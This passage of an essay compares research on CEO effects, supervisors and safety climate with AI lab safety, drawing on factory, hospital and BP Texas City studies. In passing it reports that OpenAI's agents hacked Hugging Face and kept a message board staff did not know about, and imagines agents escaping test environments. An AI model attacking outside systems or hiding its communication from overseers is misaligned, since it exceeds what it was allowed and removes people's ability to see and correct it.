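Most management scholars have used a different approach, which doesn't require executives to move between companies. They take the variation in profits across many companies and years and attribute part of it to the year, part to the industry and part to the firm. They then measure how much of the rest coincides with changes of chief executive. This is the CEO effect, the share of variation in a company outcome that they statistically attribute to who is chief executive. A large CEO effect means that chief executives differ, but not that they are good, because disastrous ones add to it as much as brilliant ones do.

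Researchers most often estimate that chief executives account for about 15% of the variation in profit, according to Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*. In a 2007 study they cite as typical, the chief executive accounted for 13.4% of the variation in return on assets (profit relative to what a company owns), the firm for 19.1%, the industry for 11.8% and the year for 3.6%. The remaining 52% or so was unexplained.

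In 2014 the management scholar Markus Fitza argued that most of the CEO effect, the share of variation in profits attributed to chief executives, could be chance. Using real profits, he estimated the effect at 17.7%. Then he replaced every profit figure with a random number and ran the same analysis 100 times. Chief executives can't influence random numbers, so the result should have been about zero, but it averaged 13.3%. He concluded that only about 4% to 5% of the variation in profits could clearly be attributed to chief executives rather than chance.

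Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise and got similar raw figures, but they objected that Fitza hadn't corrected for the number of chief executives in the analysis.

| CEO effect on return on assets | Real profits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's 2014 analysis | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Same method, Quigley and Graffin's sample | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| With a correction for the number of terms | 13.0% | 0.0% |
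| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

The 11% comes from accidental fit. Quigley and Graffin had 20,348 yearly profit figures, covering 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms. Once each firm has its own average, the analysis can freely adjust the effects of 2,228 chief executives. Each adjustable effect fits about one part in 20,348 of the noise by accident, so together they fit about 2,228/20,348, or 11%. Adjusted R-squared removes this kind of fit. The multilevel model, which treats chief executives as grouped within firms and firms within industries, avoids nearly all of it.

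So Quigley and Graffin were right about the statistical artefact, but they conceded that they hadn't dealt with luck that lasts for a chief executive's whole time in the job. A new boss may inherit a successful product from a predecessor or, like Mary Barra at General Motors, a recall of faulty ignition switches. They thought such luck would probably cancel out over many chief executives, because it makes some look more distinctive than they are and others less.

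Luck inflates the CEO effect even if it averages out to zero, because the effect measures how widely results vary between chief executives. Suppose half of all chief executives truly add two points to profits and the other half subtract two, and that luck independently adds or subtracts another two. Half of them will appear to make no difference, because their luck offsets their skill. The others will appear to add or subtract four. Luck therefore raises the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) from 4 to 8, so half of the apparent CEO effect is luck.

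Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from chance whichever method one uses. Estimates of the share of variation in profit due to CEOs therefore range from almost nothing to more than a fifth, depending largely on those assumptions.

### Social responsibility, where luck matters less

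Profit is a poor stand-in for safety practice because a lab can choose whether to fund a safety team but can't choose how much profit it makes. The closest thing to safety practice that scholars have studied in this way is corporate social responsibility, meaning what companies do for their workers, neighbours, customers and the environment beyond what the law requires. Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022), in *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?*, chose it because companies decide on it deliberately and chance should play little part. In a 2007 survey for the United Nations, 71% of firms said the chief executive was in charge of it.

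Their main data covered 1,199 chief executives at 819 American firms from 1993 to 2015. A rating agency had given each firm points for its strengths, such as good treatment of employees, and the researchers subtracted points for its failings. The chief executive accounted for 29.8% of the variation in the scores, the year for 3.9% and the industry for 4.1%. The firm's condition just before the chief executive took over, including its earlier score, accounted for 33.8%. When the researchers used a second agency's ratings, the chief executive accounted for 30.3%.

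The figure depends heavily on what one compares a chief executive with, as Wernicke and colleagues show with an imaginary firm whose three successive chief executives score 5, 10 and 12. Older methods compare each of them with the firm's average, which is 9, so the second contributed 1 and the third contributed 3. The method behind the 30% figure compares each with the predecessor, so the second contributed 5 and the third only 2, which reverses their ranking.

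Wernicke and colleagues found a smaller CEO effect when they applied the other methods to the same ratings. It was 22.3% with a multilevel model, 12.7% with the traditional division of variance and 6.8% with Bertrand and Schoar's mover method, although the last estimate was based on only 48 chief executives who had moved between companies.

To estimate what would happen if two labs exchanged leaders, it makes more sense to compare a leader with their predecessor than with an average that includes later leaders. But the effects of anything else that changed at the firm can then be mistaken for the new leader's. If OpenAI had appointed a new chief executive in June 2026, a month before its agents hacked Hugging Face, the whole increase in caution that followed would be attributed to that person, even if Altman would have done the same.

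The comparison also needs a previous chief executive, and Anthropic has not had one because Dario Amodei has led it since its founding. Even in older firms, earlier chief executives partly shaped the condition that a new one inherits, so some of the 33.8% that Wernicke and colleagues attribute to the firm may be the influence of leaders who have left.

Another reason not to apply the 30% figure directly to AI safety is that the CEO effect was larger for good works than for failings, where it was 21.2% and industry accounted for another 13.5%. A chief executive can start a charity programme or publish a safety framework by deciding to, but avoiding harm takes a lot of competent work by other people, and much of safety practice is work of that kind.

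### When the chief executive is suddenly gone

Companies choose their leaders, which is a problem for all these methods. A board that wants to cut costs may hire a known cost-cutter, but it might have cut costs under anyone. Departures due to death, illness or ordinary retirement reduce this problem, because the board didn't time them to suit a new plan.

Fee and colleagues compared these unplanned departures with departures that the board had probably brought about. Company policies changed no more than usual after the unplanned departures. They changed unusually sharply after the others, and more so when the board was likely to have many candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues think the new chief executives caused some of these changes, and that the board picked them with the changes in mind.

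If a board appoints a chief executive to make a change it already wants, part of the power lies with the board. The change may still require a leader, but the board would have looked for someone else if this one had been unavailable. This suggests that when a lab changes course after a planned change of chief executive, the new course is weak evidence of that person's own influence, because the people who made the appointment may already have decided on it.

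Wernicke and colleagues ran a similar check on social responsibility, partly with data from Fee and colleagues. For 359 changes of chief executive that boards had probably not engineered, the CEO effect was 26.9%, only slightly lower than in the full sample. The two studies asked different questions, so their results conflict less than they appear to. Fee and colleagues tested whether policies changed more than they normally do, whereas Wernicke and colleagues measured how much of the variation lined up with who was in charge. Ratings can drift for years for other reasons, and some of that drift will line up with a leader's time in office. It would help to run the same method with chief executives assigned at random, as Jarosiewicz and Ross did.

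A temporary absence is a cleaner test because the company keeps the same chief executive. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) linked hospital records to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, operating profitability fell by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level, and investment also fell. The effect was about half as large when another senior manager went into hospital.

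To check whether bad business had made the bosses ill, rather than the other way round, Bennedsen and colleagues looked only at illnesses that stress doesn't cause, and then only at the deadliest diseases, for which nobody delays treatment until a quiet month. The result held both times. Ten days in hospital probably meant a much longer absence from work, since people who spent four to six days there missed an average of 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who were never admitted.

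This is good evidence that chief executives do something useful, though mostly at small and medium-sized firms, as Bennedsen's business school noted (INSEAD, 2020). It is weaker evidence for the top-down claim, which requires that different leaders would make different decisions. The evidence compares having a chief executive at work with not having one, and a firm could do badly without one even if every candidate for the job would have made the same decisions.

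### English hospitals

Hospitals are a useful comparison for labs because they are complicated organisations in which specialists do dangerous work that the person in charge may not fully understand. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019), in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, studied 469 chief executives of public hospitals in England between 2000 and 2014. The hospitals had an average of 4,500 employees. The outcomes included infections and deaths after heart attacks, strokes and broken hips, so the study is about as close as research on chief executives comes to everyday safety, apart from work on workplace injuries.

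Hospital boards evidently thought that chief executives differed. After allowing for the hospital and other circumstances, the pay gap between a chief executive a quarter of the way up the pay scale and one three quarters of the way up was 12% of average pay. Janke and colleagues then used Bertrand and Schoar's method on 95 chief executives who had run two hospitals for at least two years each. The effects were statistically significant, but if a hospital did unusually well or badly under a chief executive, the next hospital that person ran typically didn't do the same. Janke and colleagues concluded that the effects mostly reflected events at one hospital at one time.

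The researchers also checked whether boards had been sending the best chief executives to the most troubled hospitals, which would hide their talent, and found little sign of it. They found some evidence that longer stays and a better match between chief executive and hospital made a difference. The chief executives who moved had a median of only four years in a job, which isn't long to change a large hospital. These executives also had to meet government targets and couldn't set doctors' and nurses' pay, which was fixed nationally.

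Lab leaders have more freedom than the hospital chief executives had, and some of them understand the work better. Only 7% of the hospital chief executives were doctors, while Demis Hassabis and Jakub Pachocki are scientists who can read the research themselves. But the hospital findings give a reason to doubt that a leader who can change a budget can as easily change how thousands of people do careful work. The findings on social responsibility might be the better guide to a chief executive's influence on a lab's safety framework, and the hospital findings might be the better guide to their influence on how thoroughly a team tests a model at the end of a long week.

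### Where leaders have the most room

Many scholars now think a chief executive's influence depends on managerial discretion, the range of choices a leader really has. Law, custom, lack of money and an organisation's sheer size can all narrow it. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, summarise earlier work that found larger CEO effects in the United States than in Japan, and larger ones in recent decades than in the years after the Second World War. Their own comparison of 1,501 private and 178 listed Swedish firms found a larger effect in the private firms. They add that a leader with many options may still prefer the status quo.

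CEOs' influence on social responsibility depends only moderately on how much discretion they have. Wernicke and colleagues found that CEOs accounted for 32.7% of the variation in social responsibility in industries that give leaders a lot of discretion, and 27.0% in industries that give them little. The gap between firms with plentiful and scarce spare resources was almost the same size. Even in the high-discretion industries, about two thirds of the variation came from other factors or remained unexplained.

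The Danish study found that chief executives mattered more in fast-growing firms, in firms with concentrated power (such as family firms and those with no board) and in industries with highly educated employees. The education finding is relevant here because people who think that researchers run the labs often point to how skilled and scarce those researchers are. Bennedsen and colleagues' result suggests that having expert staff doesn't make the chief executive less important and may even do the opposite, perhaps because experts can do so many different things that somebody has to choose among them.

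Dessein and Santos offer a theory of why complicated settings magnify differences between leaders. In their model a manager has two tasks, and something unexpected happens in each. The manager studies the two surprises, chooses a response to each and explains the plan to the staff, who must then carry it out together. For each task the payoff is:

θ² − (a − θ)² − β × (average of (a − s)² over the staff)

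Here θ is the size of the surprise, a is the manager's response and s is what a member of staff does. The payoff falls if the response doesn't fit the surprise, or if staff don't act in line with the response. β measures how much poor coordination lowers the payoff. When β is high enough, the manager does best to explain a new plan for only one task and leave the other on its standard setting (a = 0), which everyone can follow without being told.

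Dessein and Santos use marketing and operations as their two tasks. Suppose instead that the tasks are product and safety at a lab, and that a surprise of size 10 has occurred in each. A leader with a product background interprets the product news well and estimates that surprise at 8. The same leader finds the safety evidence unclear, stays close to the assumption that nothing unusual has happened, and estimates 3. If staff understand the plan perfectly, the expected gain from responding to a surprise is the square of the estimate, which is 64 for product and 9 for safety. The leader therefore announces a product plan, and safety practice doesn't change.

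In this theory, leaders who expect to end up with a product plan will see time spent on safety as wasted, so they will study products even more closely and notice even less about safety. A leader who started out slightly better informed about safety would instead focus increasingly on safety. Two labs with the same technology could end up with very different plans because of a small difference between their leaders. In a simpler business, where managers could learn enough about both tasks, they would benefit from studying the one they knew less about, and the difference between leaders would shrink.

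Dessein and Santos write that managers with a pronounced style are likely to be the best choice at start-ups and technology companies. Frontier labs fit that description well. They also grow fast and employ very highly educated people, and at xAI power is concentrated in Elon Musk. For these reasons, leaders probably matter more at labs than at the average company in these studies, at least for strategy and budgets.

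However, the model has only one manager, while a lab can have a chief scientist who follows the safety evidence and a president who follows the product. Its staff also have no information of their own to report, whereas such information gives staff real authority in Aghion and Tirole's model. The single-manager model also depends on the manager's attention being scarce. If chief executives can use AI agents to read every test log, they may have less need to choose between attending to product and attending to safety, and labs with different leaders might become more alike.

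## In hazardous work, does safety follow executives, supervisors or workers?

Most research on chief executives concerns decisions they take at head office, but researchers on workplace safety have studied whether factory workers still follow the rules when an order is late. They can check injury records, watch people work, and ask workers what their bosses really want. They study executives, supervisors and workers, who correspond roughly to a lab's executives, team leads and research staff.

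### Measuring a safety climate

Researchers measure safety climate, which is workers' shared perception of how much safety counts when it conflicts with speed or output. They learn little by asking about official policy, because almost any chief executive will say that safety comes first. If a supervisor tells workers to skip a procedure whenever production falls behind, the workers will soon conclude that speed matters more, even if official policy puts safety first.

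Zohar and Luria (2005), in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate*, measured safety climate with two questionnaires, one about top management and one about the worker's direct supervisor. Each had 16 statements, which workers rated from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The statements about top management included whether they correct hazards quickly even if it costs a lot, consider safety when setting production schedules and promoting people, and give safety staff enough power. Those about the supervisor included whether he or she is strict about safety at the end of a shift, when everyone wants to go home.

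Company climate is the average answer to the first questionnaire across a whole company, and group climate is the average answer to the second within one work group. The averages are meaningful only if people in the same company or group mostly agree, which Zohar and Luria checked. An AI lab could use nearly the same statements, with launch dates in place of production schedules.

The questionnaires cover only managers. Zohar and Luria left out coworkers, workers' knowledge and several other matters to keep their theory simple. Beus, Payne and colleagues (2019) later identified seven signs that workers use to judge how much safety matters, one of which is how their coworkers behave. So Zohar and Luria could find out which managers matter more, but not whether managers matter more than coworkers.

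### 401 work groups in 36 factories

The study covered 3,952 production workers, 88% of those approached, in small and medium-sized metal, food, plastics and chemical plants. Over the next three months, observers visited each group seven times at random and used a checklist to record how often people worked safely. The average was 66% of the time. A senior inspector separately scored each plant on how well it controlled physical hazards such as noise, fire and toxic substances.

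The table gives the correlations between the two climates and the two outcomes. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| | Company climate | Group climate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour in the work group | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Control of physical hazards in the plant | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Workers' behaviour went mainly with what they thought of their supervisor. Zohar and Luria then tested whether company climate affected behaviour in any other way than through the groups. The two climates had a correlation of 0.41 with each other. If company climate worked only through group climate, its correlation with behaviour should be about 0.41 × 0.38, or 0.16, and the real figure of 0.20 is not much higher. One can also estimate how strongly each climate predicts behaviour when the other stays constant:

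Company climate: (0.20 − 0.41 × 0.38) / (1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.05

Group climate: (0.38 − 0.41 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.41²) ≈ 0.36

These figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. Among groups with equally strict supervisors, those with a company climate one standard deviation better behave only 0.05 standard deviations more safely on average.

This is a rough calculation, but Zohar and Luria's own statistical model, which allowed for how dangerous each plant was, gave a similar result. Company climate alone explained 5% of the variation in behaviour. Adding group climate raised this to 19%, and company climate then no longer made a statistically significant difference.

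Executives still matter. Company climate explained 16% of the variation in group climate, so executives who took safety seriously tended to have supervisors who did too. The executives' influence on behaviour seems to go through the supervisors. Zohar and Luria think this is because a supervisor's praise or criticism comes every day, while a pay rise or promotion comes months later, if at all.

Executives look much more important in the bottom row of the table. A supervisor can insist on ear protection but can't buy a quieter machine. Similarly, executives at a lab might determine whether researchers have a secure environment for dangerous tests, while team leads might determine how carefully researchers use it.

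Only 36 companies took part, so the study could easily have missed a small direct effect of company climate. The observers came after the survey, which helps establish cause and effect, but a supervisor may also find it easier to support a group that was already careful.

#### Differences inside one company

Group climates varied a lot within the same company. Their standard deviation was 0.60 points inside the average company and 0.72 across all 401 groups, so differences within companies made up about 70% (0.60²/0.72²) of the variance between groups. Some of that is noise, because a group had only about ten people. Even so, a worker who wanted a more careful workplace might have gained more by changing groups within the same company than by moving to another company.

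Zohar and Luria attribute these differences to supervisors' discretion. No set of procedures covers every situation, and procedures often conflict with the production target, so somebody has to decide which takes priority. They support this explanation with their finding that groups differed less in companies with detailed procedures and in companies where workers agreed about top management's priorities, and least in companies with both. But groups also do different jobs, and a maintenance crew faces more unexpected situations than production-line workers do, so supervisors may not be responsible for the whole difference.

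Supervisors seem to use their discretion more often to add caution than to cut corners. Of the groups whose safety climate differed from their company's by at least one standard deviation, 84.2% were on the safer side. The average group score was lower than the average company score (3.37 against 3.69), so Zohar and Luria presumably adjusted for the difference between the two scales. They suggest that executives tolerate a supervisor who is more careful than company policy requires, at least while the burden is small, but not one who is less careful.

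Frontier research is among the least routine kinds of work, so team leads at a lab should have plenty of discretion. If Zohar and Luria are right, an outsider who compared one team at Alder with one team at Birch would learn more about the two team leads than about the two labs. Team leads get little attention in either the popular view or the case for watching the staff.

### From the chief executive to an injury

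The factory study treated top management as a single group. In *Safety in the C-Suite*, Tucker, Ogunfowora and Ehr (2016) tried to trace the influence of the chief executive alone. They surveyed 229 senior managers, 1,398 supervisors and 2,714 frontline workers at 54 organisations in Saskatchewan, Canada. The organisations had between 15 and 3,085 employees, and 43% were in the public sector (Tucker and Germain, 2017, *New Research*).

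They found a chain with three links:

1. Where senior managers rated their chief executive as more committed to safety, supervisors rated top management as a whole as more committed.
2. Where supervisors rated top management as more committed, frontline workers reported more support for safety from their supervisors.
3. Workers who reported more support from their supervisors reported fewer injuries.

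Different people answered the questions at each level until the last link, so one person's tendency to answer positively couldn't have produced the whole pattern. Tucker and Germain conclude that a chief executive directly influences mostly the inner circle of senior managers. They take this as evidence against the belief that a boss's charisma influences the whole organisation at once.

Influence tends to weaken as it passes through several people. Suppose, for illustration, that one standard deviation more commitment at each level produced half a standard deviation more at the next, and that workers' commitment affected injuries just as strongly. The chief executive's total effect on injuries would then be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or an eighth of a standard deviation. Each further layer of management would halve it again.

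*Leading to Safety* (Tucker, 2016) also reported simpler comparisons from the wider project. The next table shows these for 65 organisations, and they have many of the same limitations. Negative numbers mean that organisations with more commitment had fewer injuries. Numbers between about -0.26 and 0.26 could easily be due to chance.

| Whose commitment to safety | Injuries that cost working time | Minor injuries |
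|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, as rated by senior managers | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| Top management, as rated by employees | −0.54 | −0.20 |
| Supervisors, as rated by employees | −0.47 | −0.06 |

Here supervisors' commitment is no more strongly linked to safety than top management's. But employees who rated one highly usually rated the other highly too (the correlation was 0.82), so these figures can't separate the two. Commitment at every level was associated with fewer serious injuries but had no clear relationship with minor ones. This is strange, because a relationship with minor injuries should be easier to detect when there are more of them.

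For 31 organisations, Tucker could compare commitment in one year with injuries in the next. The only measure that clearly predicted fewer lost-time injuries was whether senior managers' performance reviews covered safety, with a correlation of −0.42. No group's commitment clearly predicted them. In the 54-organisation data, Tucker and colleagues also found that when these reviews covered safety, top management's support for safety was strong even if senior managers rated the chief executive as less ethical.

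That complicates the claim that leaders set safety practice. If a lab's performance reviews can promote safety as well as a conscientious chief executive can, two labs might differ because only one has such reviews. Swapping their leaders would then change little until somebody abolished the reviews. However, some leader probably had to introduce them.

All of this evidence comes from organisations that volunteered. Tucker (2015) noted in *Fostering Leadership Commitment to Occupational Safety in Saskatchewan* that most of the 54 had signed a public safety charter. Chief executives who sign such a charter probably care more about safety than average, or want to appear to, and a study with few careless ones may underestimate their effect. The injuries were also self-reported, and workers who resent their supervisor may remember more of them. The main survey took place at one point in time,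 so a good safety record could have made managers think better of their chief executive.

### Chief executives' backgrounds and injury records

Other researchers have matched federal injury records for American companies with facts about the companies' chief executives instead of using surveys. Their samples are much larger, but they can't observe how a chief executive might affect injuries.

In *Leading safely*, Zhang, Molchanov and colleagues (2025) studied "generalists", meaning chief executives who had held many positions in many firms and industries. Workplaces run by firms with generalist chief executives had a 12.72% lower rate of injury and illness, which is about one fewer case per 100 full-time workers each year, from an average of 7.7.

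The headline figure is the largest of several estimates, and it gives more weight to companies with many sites. When Zhang and colleagues took one average per company, the gap was 0.48 cases out of 5.6, or about 9%. When they reweighted the data to make the two groups of companies similar in size, debt and other characteristics, the gap fell to about 7% by either method.

More importantly, the main comparison is between different companies in the same industry, and a well-run company may both have few injuries and prefer to hire generalists. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at companies that changed chief executives. After a generalist replaced a specialist, injuries fell by 1.1 cases per 100 workers relative to similar companies, and by 1.6 when they counted only departures for reasons such as retirement or illness. After a specialist replaced a generalist, injuries rose by 0.85, but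 the rise was no longer distinguishable from chance under the same restriction. These tests used only 24 and 33 matched pairs, and Zhang and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out other explanations. They also mention that Elon Musk, a generalist, doesn't fit the pattern, since SpaceX has faced scrutiny over its safety record.

A chief executive's temperament may matter as well as their career. *Better safe than sorry* (Qian, Balaji and colleagues, 2024) found fewer injuries at large companies whose chief executives focused on preventing losses than at those whose chief executives focused on making gains. *Does CEO overconfidence affect workplace safety?* (Chen, Ofosu and colleagues, 2023) found more injuries under overconfident chief executives, especially where headquarters made more of the decisions. Strong unions and good corporate governance reduced the difference.

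But Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Safety First! Overconfident CEOs and Reduced Workplace Accidents*. In their data for 1992 to 2015, companies with overconfident chief executives had fewer industrial accidents. They think this is because overconfident people overspend on new equipment, which happens to be safer than old equipment. Both results could be right, since Chen and colleagues measured injury rates and Banerjee and colleagues counted accidents. A chief executive could overwork people and still buy them better machines. But if researchers can convincingly explain a correlation in either direction, the explanation adds little evidence beyond the correlation itself.

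Living through a natural disaster in childhood is the oddest of the chief executive traits linked to safety, but it has the best claim to be a cause. Michel Magnan and two colleagues traced where more than 500 chief executives had lived between the ages of five and 15, and identified those who had been through a severe flood, hurricane or earthquake. Companies run by those executives had almost 24% fewer injuries than comparable ones, according to Concordia University's *CEOs who have lived through natural disasters tend to prioritize safer workplaces*. The disasters happened decades before the injuries were recorded, so at least the direction of any effect is clear.

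That doesn't settle the matter, because boards still choose whom to hire, and people who grow up in places with many hurricanes may differ in other ways. The researchers explained in Claims Journal in 2026 that they counted only the top tenth by economic damage as exposed. If that means a tenth of the chief executives, the result depends on about 50 executives.

The effect was largest where the chief executive had more power over the board. Other work suggests that the source of a chief executive's power also matters. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* found fewer injuries under chief executives whose power came from their position in the company's structure, but more under those whose power came from ownership. In *Are Employees Safer When the CEO Looks Greedy?*, O'Sullivan, Zolotoy and colleagues found safer workplaces under chief executives who seemed greedy,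 perhaps because they know people would not forgive them for an accident.

Researchers have tested many traits of chief executives, several of them on the same decade of injury records, so some will correlate with injuries by chance. The studies are more persuasive as a group because Zhang, Qian, Chen and Magnan, each with their own colleagues, all link safer companies to lighter workloads or more dangerous ones to heavier workloads. Workload is a plausible way for a chief executive to affect thousands of people without meeting them. A lab executive who brings a launch forward by a month can change how many tests a team finishes without mentioning safety.

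### What workers bring with them

A direct test of the interchangeability claim would need to follow workers from one employer to another, and none of these studies does. *Workplace Safety* (2009), a meta-analysis by Michael Christian and colleagues, comes closest. It combines the results of earlier studies to compare personal factors, such as personality, knowledge and motivation, with situational factors, such as leadership and safety climate.

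Workers' safety knowledge and motivation to work safely were most strongly related to how safely they behaved, followed closely by safety climate. Accidents and injuries were most strongly related to the work group's safety climate.

The first result may favour the workers less than it seems to, because knowledge and motivation can change. An employer can teach people about hazards, and a supervisor can make them stop caring. In Christian and colleagues' model, climate and personality both affect behaviour partly through knowledge and motivation. So a careful worker who moves to a careless factory will keep the knowledge but may lose the motivation.

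Knowledge matters more at a lab, where it takes years to acquire. If Alder's testers know how to find a hidden flaw in a model and Birch's don't, swapping them would immediately change testing at both labs, even if both groups cared equally. If the interchangeability claim is wrong, this is the most plausible reason.

Whether workers stay also seems to matter. In *Rank-and-File Employee Stock Options and Workplace Safety*, Chen, Ofosu and colleagues found lower injury rates where ordinary employees had stock options, which they attributed to people staying longer and cooperating more. Lab staff often own shares too, but factory workers with options still want to avoid being injured themselves, while researchers with shares may gain from an early launch whose risks fall mostly on other people.

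### Experiments on managers

An experiment can avoid most of the problems above, because the researchers decide which managers change their behaviour. Dov Zohar, of the factory study, has run several. One took place at a large manufacturer in Nova Scotia, and the Institute for Work & Health called its results promising in *Safety climate has "great potential" in reducing workplace injury rates*.

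In a later experiment, *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication* (2014), Zohar and Polachek changed only how supervisors talked. They asked seven to nine workers per supervisor what the supervisor had said in their most recent conversation. Randomly chosen supervisors then had two individual feedback sessions over 12 weeks about how well they combined safety with production in these everyday conversations. The other supervisors got no feedback.

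Safety climate and scores from separate safety audits improved in the first group, but neither changed in the control group. The executives and workers stayed the same throughout, so the supervisors must have made the difference. However, the final measurements came only eight weeks after the programme ended, and supervisors can return to old habits later.

In *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around* (2015), Anita Tucker (not the Tucker of the Saskatchewan study) and Sara Singer tested an 18-month programme in randomly selected hospitals. Senior managers visited the wards, watched the work, asked staff about problems and helped to solve them. Fifty-six work areas took part.

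On average, the visits made things worse. Staff in the programme rated their area's improvement lower than staff elsewhere did. Areas did better if they concentrated on easy-to-solve problems and if a senior manager took responsibility for getting them solved. Tucker and Singer concluded that senior managers' presence doesn't help unless something gets fixed. A visit might make things worse if, for example, a nurse tells a senior manager that the supply cupboard is always empty and it is still empty three months later.

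These experiments took place in different industries and measured different things, so it would be unfair to conclude from them that supervisors influence safety most. But both fit what Zohar and Luria found. People judge priorities by how managers respond to immediate problems, and supervisors have far more chances to respond. An executive who attends a lab's safety meeting and then gives the team no more computing power may do more harm than one who stays away.

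### From factories to labs

The psychological findings in this research are the most likely to apply to labs. Engineers, like factory workers, have to work out which of their employer's goals to sacrifice when they can't meet them all, and they will look at what happened to the last person who delayed something. There is no obvious reason why staff with doctorates would make this decision differently.

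The outcomes are much less alike. A company with 1,000 workers and the average injury rate in Zhang and colleagues' data has 77 cases a year, so a 13% improvement means about ten fewer, which a researcher can detect across many companies. Labs worry most about failures that are rare and very large. Suppose Birch has a severe incident once every five years on average, and a new chief executive halves the risk. If incidents happen independently, the chance of five years without one rises from 37% to 61%. A clean record over those five years would therefore be weak evidence that the new chief executive was any better.

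Factory workers can also usually see the hazard. They know if a machine has no guard, so their opinion of how seriously management takes safety is informative. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff didn't know about the agents' message board, so they could honestly have given the company top marks for safety climate. A survey would be useful for showing outsiders whether staff feel able to slow down when they are worried, but it wouldn't show whether they are worried about the right things.

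Supervisors may matter less as AI agents take over more of the work. Zohar and Luria's explanation depends on people responding to daily praise and criticism. An agent takes its priorities from its training and instructions, and a lab can give the same training and instructions to thousands of agents at once. That could remove much of the variation between teams and give more influence to whoever writes the instructions. The lab would also lose the supervisors who were more careful than company policy required.

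A leader can care sincerely about injuries and still preside over a disaster, because preventing falls and burns is a different task from preventing an explosion. Tucker's 2015 talk included a story that Tony Hayward, BP's chief executive, told in a 2009 lecture. At the funeral of a BP worker in Venezuela in the 1990s, the man's mother beat Hayward's chest and asked why he had let it happen. Hayward said this convinced him that a leader has a duty of care to everyone in the organisation. Months after the lecture, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded.

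## What do major accidents show about leaders and engineers?

Deepwater Horizon was BP's second disaster in five years. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at the company's refinery in Texas City, Texas, had killed 15 people and injured 180. BP then paid for an outside panel, led by the former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries.

*The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (Baker, Bowman and colleagues, 2007) distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which are rare but can kill many people at once, including neighbours.

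A company can get better at preventing everyday injuries while getting worse at preventing major accidents, because the two take different work. Handrails and reminders about seat belts can reduce injuries within months. Dealing with a corroding pipe takes an inspector, money and a shutdown, and usually nothing happens if the work is put off for another year. Baker and colleagues found that BP had greatly improved its injury rates and wrongly took this as evidence that its refineries were under control. Six days before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, the refinery's head told supervisors that its safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever", according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Three workers had died there in 2004, but the injury rate that BP used to calculate bonuses left out deaths.

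A lab could make the same mistake if it measured how often its chatbot gives harmful answers, and saw the rate fall every month, but never checked whether its agents could get out of their test environment.

### BP Texas City

According to AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, operators restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which shot out of an open stack. Managers already knew that the tower's level gauge and two other pieces of equipment were faulty. The operators had grown used to working without good readings. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, they had let the liquid rise above the gauge's range without reporting it.

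Many people at the refinery expected a serious accident. A 2002 study counted more than 80 leaks of oil and gas products in two years and warned of a major accident. In late 2004, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". The refinery's own safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, warned that someone would probably be killed at the site in the next 12 to 18 months.

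Some of these warnings didn't reach BP's chief executive, John Browne. Each refinery was supposed to report to him on safety every year, but staff merged the refineries' reports and managers above them summarised the result. The summary he received for 2004 praised progress on safety and didn't mention the deaths at Texas City.

But the executives in charge of refining were told about the refinery's problems. The 2002 study was sent to London, and in February 2005 two vice presidents came to Houston for a presentation on the deaths, the survey and the state of the equipment. BP's head of safety for refining told investigators that executives had considered intervening further but decided against it because injury rates had improved.

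The same executives controlled the budget. In 1999, after BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, Browne set a target of cutting costs by 25%. The head of refining told his managers to treat it as an order. Texas City nearly met the target, partly by dropping fire drills, training courses and inspection staff. In late 2004, refining executives asked for another 25% cut, and the refinery's head won back less than half of it.

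Half of the site's bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety. In 2003 managers removed the completion of process safety tasks from the bonus formula, which left the injury rate as the only safety measure. The share of these tasks that staff completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

This is good evidence that executives' choices mattered, but not all of it points to the chief executive. One refinery head thought the 1999 cut was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut, so the same order had different effects at different sites. The decline also began under Amoco, with maintenance spending at Texas City falling 41% between 1992 and 1999. According to EHS Today's *CSB*, BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety there, and its own investigation didn't list them as a root cause. Baker and colleagues couldn't establish whether BP had ever deliberately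 withheld safety funding to save money.

They also found that each of the five refineries had its own safety culture. Staff and managers trusted each other and spoke openly at Cherry Point, in Washington State, and generally at Carson, in California, but not at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Cherry Point and Carson had both belonged to ARCO, which BP bought in 2000, while Texas City and Whiting had belonged to Amoco. Several years under one chief executive evidently hadn't made their cultures alike. Yet all five tolerated serious departures from safe practice, so BP's leaders may have set a low general standard around which the refineries varied.

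### The space shuttle Columbia

The warnings at Texas City went unheeded for years. At NASA, the US space agency, managers disposed of one in about a week.

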